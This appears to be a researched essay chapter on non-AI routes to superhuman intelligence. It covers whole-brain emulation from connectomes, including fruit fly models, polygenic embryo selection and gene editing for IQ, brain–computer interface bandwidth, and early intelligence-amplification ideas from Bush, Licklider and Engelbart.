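Researchers first record neurons in a living animal, often by making the cells glow when they are active, and switch some of them on or off to see which others respond, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

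A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how readily a neuron fires, how strongly a synapse acts or how either changes with experience. Researchers must get these values from recordings of neural activity or infer them from the cells' shapes and molecules, though electron microscopy captures little about molecules. Modellers then write an equation for each neuron, set its parameters and simulate how the neurons act on one another. Finally, they give the model a real or simulated body, because an animal's movements change what it senses next.

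Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

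Other brain models can be useful without meeting this definition. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model could predict brain activity well but would still be a simulation if it produced its predictions differently from the brain.

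### Why data is the bottleneck

The 2025 report covers five animals. The table combines findings from the report and its newer online edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Single neurons recorded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
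| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Parts of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of about 450 | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of more than a million | Tiny areas, in patients |

Wiring maps, or connectomes, have become much cheaper. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the project's short summary, extrapolates the trend to about $1 by 2030. It gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a whole mouse connectome, or about $14 per neuron, and $100 billion for a human one, or about $1.16 per neuron. The projected price would meet both.

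However, the trend comes from small animals, and mammalian neurons are larger and more branched. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by the report's project lead, Schons, says that correcting the trace of a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and cost about $1,000. At that price, corrections alone would cost $70 billion for a mouse brain. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER reduces the human work by a factor of about 80, which would bring the cost below $1 billion if it performed as well across the whole brain. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. It also lets researchers label particular molecules, which helps them infer what each cell does.

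The report's main finding is that experimental data limits brain models more than hardware or algorithms do. The worm is good evidence for this. According to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years but still can't reproduce its full behaviour. They have never recorded all its neurons at once, partly because a crawling worm bends and swings its head too quickly for the software to follow.

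Recording a mammal's brain activity is much harder. Researchers can record about a million mouse neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that, at 200 measurements per neuron per second, a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion measurements a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. According to the project's summary, data collection has improved roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, complete recordings would be about 55 years away for mice and a century away for humans, even without physical obstacles. Light doesn't reach deep into a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

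Emulating a human brain this century therefore probably depends on predicting what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which researchers can study in dead tissue for as long as they like. Schons calls this approach speculative, but researchers can test it in small animals. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then scanned the same fish's brain, so that modellers can check how well its wiring predicts its activity. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

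### What the fruit fly models reproduce

The fruit fly is the most advanced test so far of how much a wiring diagram can explain. In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of an adult female fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The completed map has 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, and took about 33 person-years to correct.

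Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map, with about 127,400 neurons, into a running model. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting value of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts per shared synapse to the g of each neuron it connects to, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and then resets. The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues had to choose freely. The others came from earlier experiments and models, the map, and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases.

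When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths, so the response depended on the wiring. They also used the model to identify the main neurons in the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

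Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91% were correct. That figure somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability. In the largest set of tests, they activated 106 types of neuron and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis, which it did for only 14. The model was right about 101 types (95%), but always predicting no movement would have been right about 92 (87%). Without this set, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

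The model's simplifications cause it to fail in some cases. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input has no effect. The model also leaves out hunger and other internal states, direct electrical connections between cells, and the slower chemical signals that alter how whole circuits respond. Its synapses have fixed strengths, so it can't learn.

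In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected Shiu and colleagues' model of the fruit fly brain to a simulated fly body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but 91% is the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that held for the model without a body. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), reports no accuracy test of the embodied fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported, citing a co-founder, that the company had mapped the fly's wiring, whereas Eon credits the existing connectome.

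Eon's simulated fly walks towards food by taste, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations to the brain model and reads the activity of a few output neurons, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from its brain to its body. Two of the model's output neurons steer, one sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers turn these signals into leg movements. Eon's programmers adapted the controllers from ones trained to imitate real flies, and chose by hand how strongly each signal would affect the body. The fly also has a model of vision, but Eon describes it as somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences behaviour.

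Eon's fly probably doesn't qualify as even a minimal emulation under the 2025 report's criteria, which require a model to represent diverse cell types. The fly model treats all neurons alike, apart from their connections and whether they excite or inhibit others. Shiu, who worked on Eon's fly, co-wrote the report.

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right. Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected the 302-neuron network of a worm to a simulated fly body (*The digital sphinx*, August 2026). They fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The combination walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues note that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's, since only the artificial network learned.

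Eon's fly has a better biological basis than that, because experiments had already linked its output neurons to turning, grooming and feeding. The timing of its grooming and feeding therefore partly reflects the fly's wiring. We can learn little about the brain from how it walks, because the controllers supply its gait. Repeating Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test on the embodied fly would help show which behaviours depend on the connectome.

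A map published in September 2026 fills one of the gaps in Eon's fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes the wiring of a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, which corresponds roughly to a spinal cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). Modellers can now trace a path from the eyes to the motor neurons, and *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) shows one such path. They could also replace some of Eon's trained controllers with the cord's own circuits. Those circuits seem important, since another fly map, published in June, suggests that local loops within the body control much of a fly's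 behaviour (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*).

The male map is not a running model, and it doesn't show how the brain learns, which is the missing piece that matters most for a singularity. Real flies form long-term memories, but Andregg acknowledges that Eon's model can't. A connectome records the synapses at one moment, while learning depends on the rules by which they change. To find those rules, researchers would have to follow the same neurons while an animal learns. A fly model can groom and feed without forming memories, but an emulated researcher would need to form them to retain each day's findings.

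### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva within three to eight years, given enough money. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, also said in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away. Its view isn't independent, because one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report.

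Schons's central cost estimate for the whole emulation depends on further technical progress. At current equipment prices, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, which is more than his central estimate for the entire project.

AI could bring these dates forward, and it already does much of the tracing, but Schons doubts it will speed up everything. Chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be preserved, swollen and imaged, and the process has dozens of steps that depend on one another. AI might help most with predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure, because that means finding patterns in data, though laboratories would still have to collect the data.

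The first human emulation would probably be a generic human brain without any particular person's memories. Schons expects its makers to combine data from many brains. Even in animals as simple as worms, 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals of the same age. Without a person's memories, a generic emulation would have to be able to learn before it could do any research, and it might need years of education. Copying a trained researcher would require a scan of that person's brain detailed enough to preserve what they know.

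### A thousand researchers at ten times the speed

An emulation of one person would be no more intelligent than that person. For emulation to lead to a singularity, its makers would have to use the advantages that software has over brains, which they could do by copying the emulation, running it faster and editing it. Andregg promises emulations that run faster than real time and can keep up with AI, pointing out that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons.

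Copying is the simplest of these. The 2025 report estimates that a running human brain model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. At 100 gigabytes a second, copying it would take three to eight hours, while raising and training a human researcher takes about 25 years. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an entire economy built on such copies.

A thousand copies of a good researcher, each running at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 years of thinking in one year. Each copy would have what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Together they might amount to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, although they would all start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

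The report estimates that simulating one human brain at normal speed would take about 10^19 calculations a second, which Schons equates to about 20,000 of today's graphics processors (GPUs). Running a thousand copies at ten times that speed would take 10^23 calculations a second, or 200 million GPUs. If each GPU used a kilowatt, including cooling, they would need about as much power as 200 large nuclear reactors produce.

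Even that assumes that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, which is unlikely. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, and the model ran 120 times slower than a brain. They had guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. To run ten times faster than a brain, the model would have to speed up 1,200-fold. The chips already spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another, and adding chips creates more traffic between them. Andregg's comparison of transistors with neurons leaves out this problem.

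Separate copies don't have to exchange signals thousands of times a second, so it would be easier to run more of them than to speed each one up. Ten thousand copies at normal speed would do as much thinking as a thousand copies at ten times normal speed, using the same number of calculations but ten times the memory.

The need for experiments would limit the copies too. If the original researcher spent one year thinking and another waiting for laboratory results, a copy running ten times as fast would finish the same project in 1.1 years instead of two. A thousand copies could work on a thousand such projects, but only if someone built them a thousand laboratories. Copies of mathematicians and programmers would gain much more, as long as they had enough computers. If, as Cotra assumes, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in AI research, 10,000 times the labour with the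 same computers would produce 100 times the output.

To start a self-reinforcing loop, the copies would have to improve chips or brain models enough to make further copies cheaper or better. Better chips would allow more copies, and perhaps faster ones, but chip factories take years to build. Better brain models would reduce the calculations each copy needs, and the copies could adopt them much sooner. But modellers can simplify a neuron only so far before the emulation stops thinking properly, and nobody knows where that limit is.

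Editing an emulated brain, rather than only copying it, could produce minds of a different quality. It would also require some understanding of how the brain thinks, which copying might not. Neuroscientists might gain that understanding before a full emulation worked and use it to build brain-inspired AI first. Once an emulation was running, though, the shortage of neural recordings would largely disappear for that brain, because its operators could read every simulated neuron at any moment. They could also edit by trial and error, making a different change to each of a thousand copies and restoring a backup if a change went wrong. At ten times human speed, each copy could do a year's work in about five weeks. The operators could then keep the version that did the best research and copy it again.

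## Changing the human brain through genes and implants

Genetic selection and brain implants start with brains that already work, whereas emulation has to reproduce a working mind before anyone can improve it. In 1993, Vinge thought intelligence amplification was a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI because it could build on human abilities, while AI developers would first have to work out what people are and then make machines that match them.

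Genetic methods act on embryos, so their results appear only when the children grow up. Brain–computer interfaces, which read signals from the nervous system or write signals to it, can change an adult's abilities within months of surgery.

### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by a tiny amount. To find them, researchers compare the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then calculate a polygenic score for one person by adding up the variants in that person's genome, weighting each by how strongly it was associated with higher results. The score can predict differences between people even if nobody knows what any of the variants does in the brain.

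Clinics can calculate such scores during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). They fertilise several of a woman's eggs, take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and rank the embryos. The parents then choose which one to implant. All the candidates are children the couple could have had anyway, so the possible benefit depends on how much those children would differ. The expected gain over choosing at random is

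gain = M × s × a

M is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, where n is the number of embryos. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of genetic potential for IQ among one couple's embryos. The accuracy, a, is the correlation between the embryos' predicted and true potential.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this kind of embryo selection in 2014. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos, compared with 15 in the whole population. Genetic theory gives the same figure if genes account for half of the variation in IQ, because a couple's embryos have about half of the population's genetic variance: 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5.

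For ten embryos, M is 1.54. A perfect score would therefore add 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points, and a score with an accuracy of 0.3 would add about 3.5. The table gives the gain for other cases.

| Embryos | M | Perfect prediction | Accuracy 0.6 | Accuracy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
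| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 14.6 | 7.3 |

Doubling the accuracy of the genetic predictor doubles the expected gain from embryo selection, but going from 10 embryos to 100 raises it by only 63%. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated that 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain of ten. This matches the paper's simplified formula, in which the gain rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. Calculating the expected maximum exactly gives 2.1 times. Neither figure matters much in practice yet, because a typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos.

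### What current scores can predict

Nobody has followed embryos chosen for intelligence into adulthood, so Karavani and colleagues simulated them. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples and simulated ten children for each of 500 pairs. The best available score explained 4.3% of the variation in the men's cognitive test results. Choosing the top-scoring embryo gained about 3 IQ points on average with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. These results agree well with the formula, because an accuracy of 0.3 corresponds to a score that explains about 4.5% of the variation in IQ.

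Scores have improved a good deal since then. The developers of one commercial score report that it explains 16.4% of the variation in a short reasoning test among people of European ancestry, while earlier scores had not passed 10%. Some of what a score predicts among strangers reflects differences in upbringing or ancestry, which don't help parents choose between embryos. So the developers also tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings, and found that its effect was only about 12% smaller than among strangers.

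With ten embryos, the sibling results imply a gain of about 6 points on the reasoning test. The test lasts only a few minutes, so it measures ability imprecisely, and correcting for that raises the gain to about 7. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not a result on one short test. The developers kept the algorithm secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check the 16.4% figure. The score also works less well for other populations. Its effect was about a third smaller in African Americans and about 40% smaller in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian sample was small.

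A gain of 6 or 7 points is already close to some estimates of the maximum from selecting among ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at 6 points, even with the best predictor that association studies could produce. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost–benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, puts it at 9. A gain of 6 requires a score that explains about 14% of the variation in IQ, and a gain of 9 requires about 30%, so the disagreement is about how much common variants can explain. If the correction for measurement error is right, the new score has already passed the 6-point limit.

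These are averages, and a single child's result could be very different. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, the score explained 15% of the variation, close to what the commercial developers now report. For average parents choosing from ten embryos, the child's expected IQ was 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. The range narrowed this much only because the researchers assumed that the score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence. Even so, the child had about a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average.

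Companies including Nucleus and Herasight now sell this kind of screening (Live Science, 2026). The same article reports that the UK, Germany and France have banned polygenic embryo selection, though loopholes remain. Much of the market concerns health. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes indexes from Herasight and Genomic Prediction that combine the risks of many diseases into one ranking. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Russell Warne and Jonathan Anomaly discuss why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Selecting for other traits as well reduces the gain in intelligence.

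Clinical researchers are more cautious than the companies. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* advises against routinely choosing embryos by these scores alone, partly because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health. The review *Foretelling the Future* calls the method experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling.

A 7-point shift could still matter for research, because it has its largest proportional effect at the top of the range. If every child came from the best of ten embryos, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly triple, from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 220. If only 5% of children did, the share would rise by about 12%.

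*SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. That rise did not set off an intelligence explosion, and a 7-point gain equals a little over two decades of it. The comparison is rough because scores may have risen more than underlying ability.

### Many generations in a dish

In iterated embryo selection, technicians would choose among embryos several times before any child was born. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes the procedure from Shulman and Bostrom's paper. Technicians would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less. They would then combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos and repeat the process.

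If each round chose the best of ten, prediction were perfect and the spread did not shrink, five rounds would add about 58 IQ points and ten would add 115. The second figure is nearly eight standard deviations, further above average than anyone alive is likely to be. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

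The real gains would be smaller. At an accuracy of 0.6, ten rounds would add at most 69 points, and accuracy would probably fall with successive rounds. Scores rely partly on variants that have no effect themselves but are usually inherited together with ones that do, and each round of mixing would break up some of those combinations. Selection would also leave less variation to choose from. After several rounds, the embryos would have combinations of variants unlike those of anyone in the original studies, and nobody could be sure that the effects still added up in the same way.

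The procedure is not yet biologically feasible, however good the scores are. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. Researchers have made eggs from stem cells in mice, but human eggs need supporting cells to mature, and these are hard to obtain. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Anomaly considers lab-made eggs a priority because they would also give ordinary embryo selection far more embryos to choose from.

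Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that crossing the descendants of a few embryos leads to inbreeding, which pairs up harmful recessive genes. Avoiding this would require either using many donors or diverting some of the selection away from intelligence. With many donors, a child would be only distantly related to the parents who raised it, which might put many parents off.

### Editing the genes directly

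Gene editing would change an embryo's genetic variants instead of choosing among those its parents passed on. It could in principle add variants that neither parent has, and it would not require hundreds of embryos or repeated rounds of breeding.

Each edit would do very little, though. Suppose that 10,000 variants contribute equally to intelligence, that each has two equally common versions, and that genes account for half of the variation in IQ. Replacing one copy of an unfavourable version would then add 0.15 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points would take 100 successful edits. Real variants differ in their effects, so editors could start with those that have the largest, but they would still need to make a great many edits.

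Editors would also need to know which variants cause the effect. Selection can rely on a variant that merely tends to accompany the causal one, because the embryo inherits both, but editing only the accompanying variant has no effect. If a third of the 100 edits hit the true causes, the gain would be 5 points, less than selecting among ten embryos with the new commercial score might achieve.

Edited embryos had led to live births by 2019, as Karavani and colleagues mention, but those edits were not meant to raise intelligence. The widely used CRISPR method cuts DNA at a chosen place, which sometimes causes the cell to lose part of a chromosome. Making 100 cuts would multiply that risk. Anomaly told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

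### Why a turn of the genetic loop takes a generation

In *SRG 4*, a reader of *Superintelligence* replaces the machine in Good's argument with an ultraintelligent person, who could produce still better people. Another reader objects that even someone far more intelligent than von Neumann would lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field. This objection is weak because a group of such people could divide the fields among themselves.

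Time is a more serious problem. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born in 2027 and might finish training as a researcher around 2052. Only then could that person start improving the methods for the next generation. If each new AI model took three months, developers could complete about 100 rounds of improvement in the same 25 years.

Iterated selection speeds up only the breeding. Ten six-month rounds would take five years, and the resulting child would still need two decades or more to grow up and learn. Scientists could keep improving the methods in the meantime, so each generation might benefit from much better technology than the last. But until the enhanced children grew up, unenhanced people and their computers would make those improvements.

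However, genetic enhancement might not need a loop to create superhuman intelligence. If ten rounds of selection worked even half as well as the simple calculation predicts, a single generation might contain thousands of people who matched or exceeded the best researchers alive today. If enough of them far exceeded that level and came to direct research, a singularity would arrive roughly 30 years after clinics first used the method. Anyone who noticed these children growing up would have warning. Clinics can't begin using the method until human stem cells reliably yield healthy sperm and eggs.

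Vinge (2010) noted that people who like intelligence amplification often regard it as safe and comforting, because someone who gradually becomes smarter could follow the change from the inside. Embryo selection doesn't offer that experience, since the parents who choose it stay as they are.

### Reading from the brain

Implants work on adults, so they avoid the generation-long delay. To read from the brain, a surgeon places electrodes in or on the part of the cortex that controls movement or speech. The patient then tries to move, write or talk while the electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons. Software learns which patterns go with which attempts and turns new activity into text, cursor movements or commands for a robotic arm.

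In 1993 Vinge thought a link between brain and computer carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. He expected such slow links to be feasible without very precise electrode placement, because the brain could learn to use whatever neurons the electrodes reached.

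Implants have proved useful at much lower rates. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute. They calculate this as 1.5 bits a second, because English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information. By the same method, a speech implant that reached 62 words a minute conveyed about 5 bits a second. Even if every letter and space were equally likely, the rates would be about 7 and 25 bits a second, well short of Vinge's 100. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, still uses handwriting and speech implants from 2021 and 2023 as examples of high performance.

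There are also few users. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* counts twelve people worldwide with an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink as of late 2025. The total for all companies and universities is higher, but implants remain an experimental treatment for people with severe disabilities. Bostrom pointed out that surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and that electrodes can shift. A paralysed person may reasonably accept those risks to communicate, but a healthy researcher who can already type 120 words a minute would need a benefit that a keyboard and screen can't provide.

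### Writing to the brain

Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives or learns something. Jiang cites an implant that produced sensations of touch, which improved a patient's control of a robotic arm. Vision has been much harder. Zheng and Meister report that, after decades of work on electrode arrays in the eye, every patient with one remained legally blind. The main companies behind the devices went out of business, leaving patients with hardware that nobody supported.

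Vinge estimated that a connection through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second. Engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. He thought adding a new high-bandwidth channel alongside the existing ones would be vastly harder, because an adult brain has no circuits to interpret its signals.

He suggested implanting the electrodes while the brain was still forming, starting with animal embryos, so that its circuits could develop around the extra input. This might overcome the problem of interpretation, but doing it in humans would bring back the generation-long delay that makes the genetic loop so slow.

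Some enthusiasts hope that implants will one day load skills directly into the brain. Jiang uses the piano to explain why this is unlikely. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's own hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying it into someone else would not produce the same playing. Stimulation might help learners improve faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom doubts it because each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format for transferring them.

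### Does the brain need more bandwidth?

The usual argument for implants as a route to superhuman intelligence is about bandwidth: people think much faster than they can type or talk, and an implant would let them communicate more of what they think. Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let humans live in symbiosis with AI, and that fingers are too slow for this.

Bostrom objects that sending more data into the brain would help only if the brain could process it. He estimated that the retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Vinge's figure for the optic nerve was lower, at about 1 million, and Zheng and Meister give an upper limit of about 100 million. On any of these estimates, the eyes deliver far more than a person can use. Upgrading nearly all of the brain to process extra data would amount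 to building an artificial general intelligence, which would not need to be inside a skull.

Zheng and Meister extend the objection to the brain's output. They measure how many distinct choices a person makes in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits a second. A competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first has to memorise its state, one of about 2^65 possibilities. In one record attempt, memorising took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, although the competitor hardly had to move while doing it.

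The cube is the more important example because it suggests that the fingers aren't the bottleneck. If thought were much faster than movement, good competitors would memorise the cube in far less time than they take to turn its faces, but they spend about as long on each. Memory champions memorise shuffled cards at about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone.

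Their figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a fixed limit. Their table gives 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. But an implant that raised a typist from 10 to 50 bits a second would only let that person communicate about as fast as the quickest existing methods allow.

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* argues that Zheng and Meister leave out too much. Paradromics makes high-data-rate implants, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It counts 14 major groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second, for a total of 465 bits a second. That calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely and independent of the one before. Real movements are smooth and coordinated, and the spinal cord and cerebellum handle much of the detail, so the choices a person makes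 amount to far less than 465 bits a second.

Paradromics is more convincing about what patients want. Hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it, and telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. High bandwidth may be essential for restoring sight or natural movement, but that would only return people to ordinary human abilities.

Jiang also sees a need for better electrodes because neural signals are noisy and spread across many cells, so decoding even a few bits a second reliably may require recording an enormous amount of raw data. Jiang expects large early gains from bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, then diminishing returns as the limit becomes how fast people form and confirm their intentions. Jiang also notes that existing measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, because they all come from people using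 their natural bodies. The blindfolded cube is evidence against such a stream, but only for one kind of thinking.

An implant might also pick up information that a person never chooses to express, such as a brief doubt about a computer's suggestion. An AI system could use such signals to notice mistakes sooner. But it would have to guess what the signals meant, and Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain without being what the person wants to say. Asking the person to confirm each guess would slow communication down again.

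### What implants would add to research

Bits per second are a poor measure of what a message can achieve. A 20-word request to an AI system contains about 100 bits by Zheng and Meister's method and takes less than eight seconds to say. An implant that delivered the request instantly would save only those seconds on a task that might take the system hours.

An implant loop could sustain itself only if better implants made engineers much better at designing the next ones. Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of the working day typing and talking to computers. An implant that reduced this time to nothing would let the engineer do 1.25 times as much work, and further improvements in speed would add nothing. Each round of improvement would be short compared with a human generation, since companies can update decoding software without surgery and design new hardware within a few years. But the loop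 can't sustain itself if output rises by only a quarter and then stops rising.

The loop could be stronger if the implant's computer did some of the thinking. Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's idea of computers as an extra layer of the brain, providing processing power while the living part provides desires and goals. Such a combination could become superhuman. Its intelligence would grow mainly because the computers improved, so the pace of growth would depend on the AI loop, and any decision that had to wait for the human would slow it down.

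Implants could do more for brain emulation, because they are one of the few ways to record single neurons in living people, and the shortage of such recordings limits brain models. Implants still cover only tiny patches of cortex. Genetic enhancement could eventually produce better researchers for any of the other routes, including people who might help make AI safe, but the first of them would not start work until the 2050s.

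## Personal devices and lifelogging as extensions of the mind

Phones, wearable cameras and AI assistants can extend memory and thought without surgery or a 25-year wait for children to grow up. They are the only form of intelligence amplification that billions of people already use. The idea is older than the personal computer, and the people who developed it disagreed about how much of the thinking humans would still do themselves.

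### From the memex to intelligence amplification

The engineer Vannevar Bush coordinated some 6,000 American scientists during the Second World War. In *As We May Think* (1945), he complained that researchers were publishing far more than anyone could use. Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics, for example, had been lost for a generation because his paper never reached the few people who could have built on it.

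Bush proposed a desk called the memex, which would hold a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm. Someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. Libraries filed each item in one place, but people think by association, so Bush designed the memex to let users link any two items by tapping a key. In his example, a reader wonders why the short Turkish bow outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades, links histories to textbooks on elasticity, and years later copies the trail of links for a friend. Bush also imagined a camera little bigger than a walnut that a scientist would wear on the forehead. He expected people to keep doing the hardest thinking, writing that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute".

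In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described tracking his own working hours in 1957 to find out how much of research is mature thought. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments that used different measures of speech against noise, and he spent hours converting the results before he could see the answer, which then took seconds.

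Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Still, his figure gives a rough ceiling for this kind of help. If a computer did all the preparation instantly and the other 15% of the work took as long as before, he would work about 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7 times as fast, and a better computer could not increase that.

Licklider expected people to set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while machines calculated, plotted and simulated. But he thought this partnership would be temporary, because machines would eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider thought this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in history.

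In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart adopted the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics. Engelbart had rejected the term at first because he had no hope of making people themselves more intelligent. He accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence belongs to a system made up of a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods.

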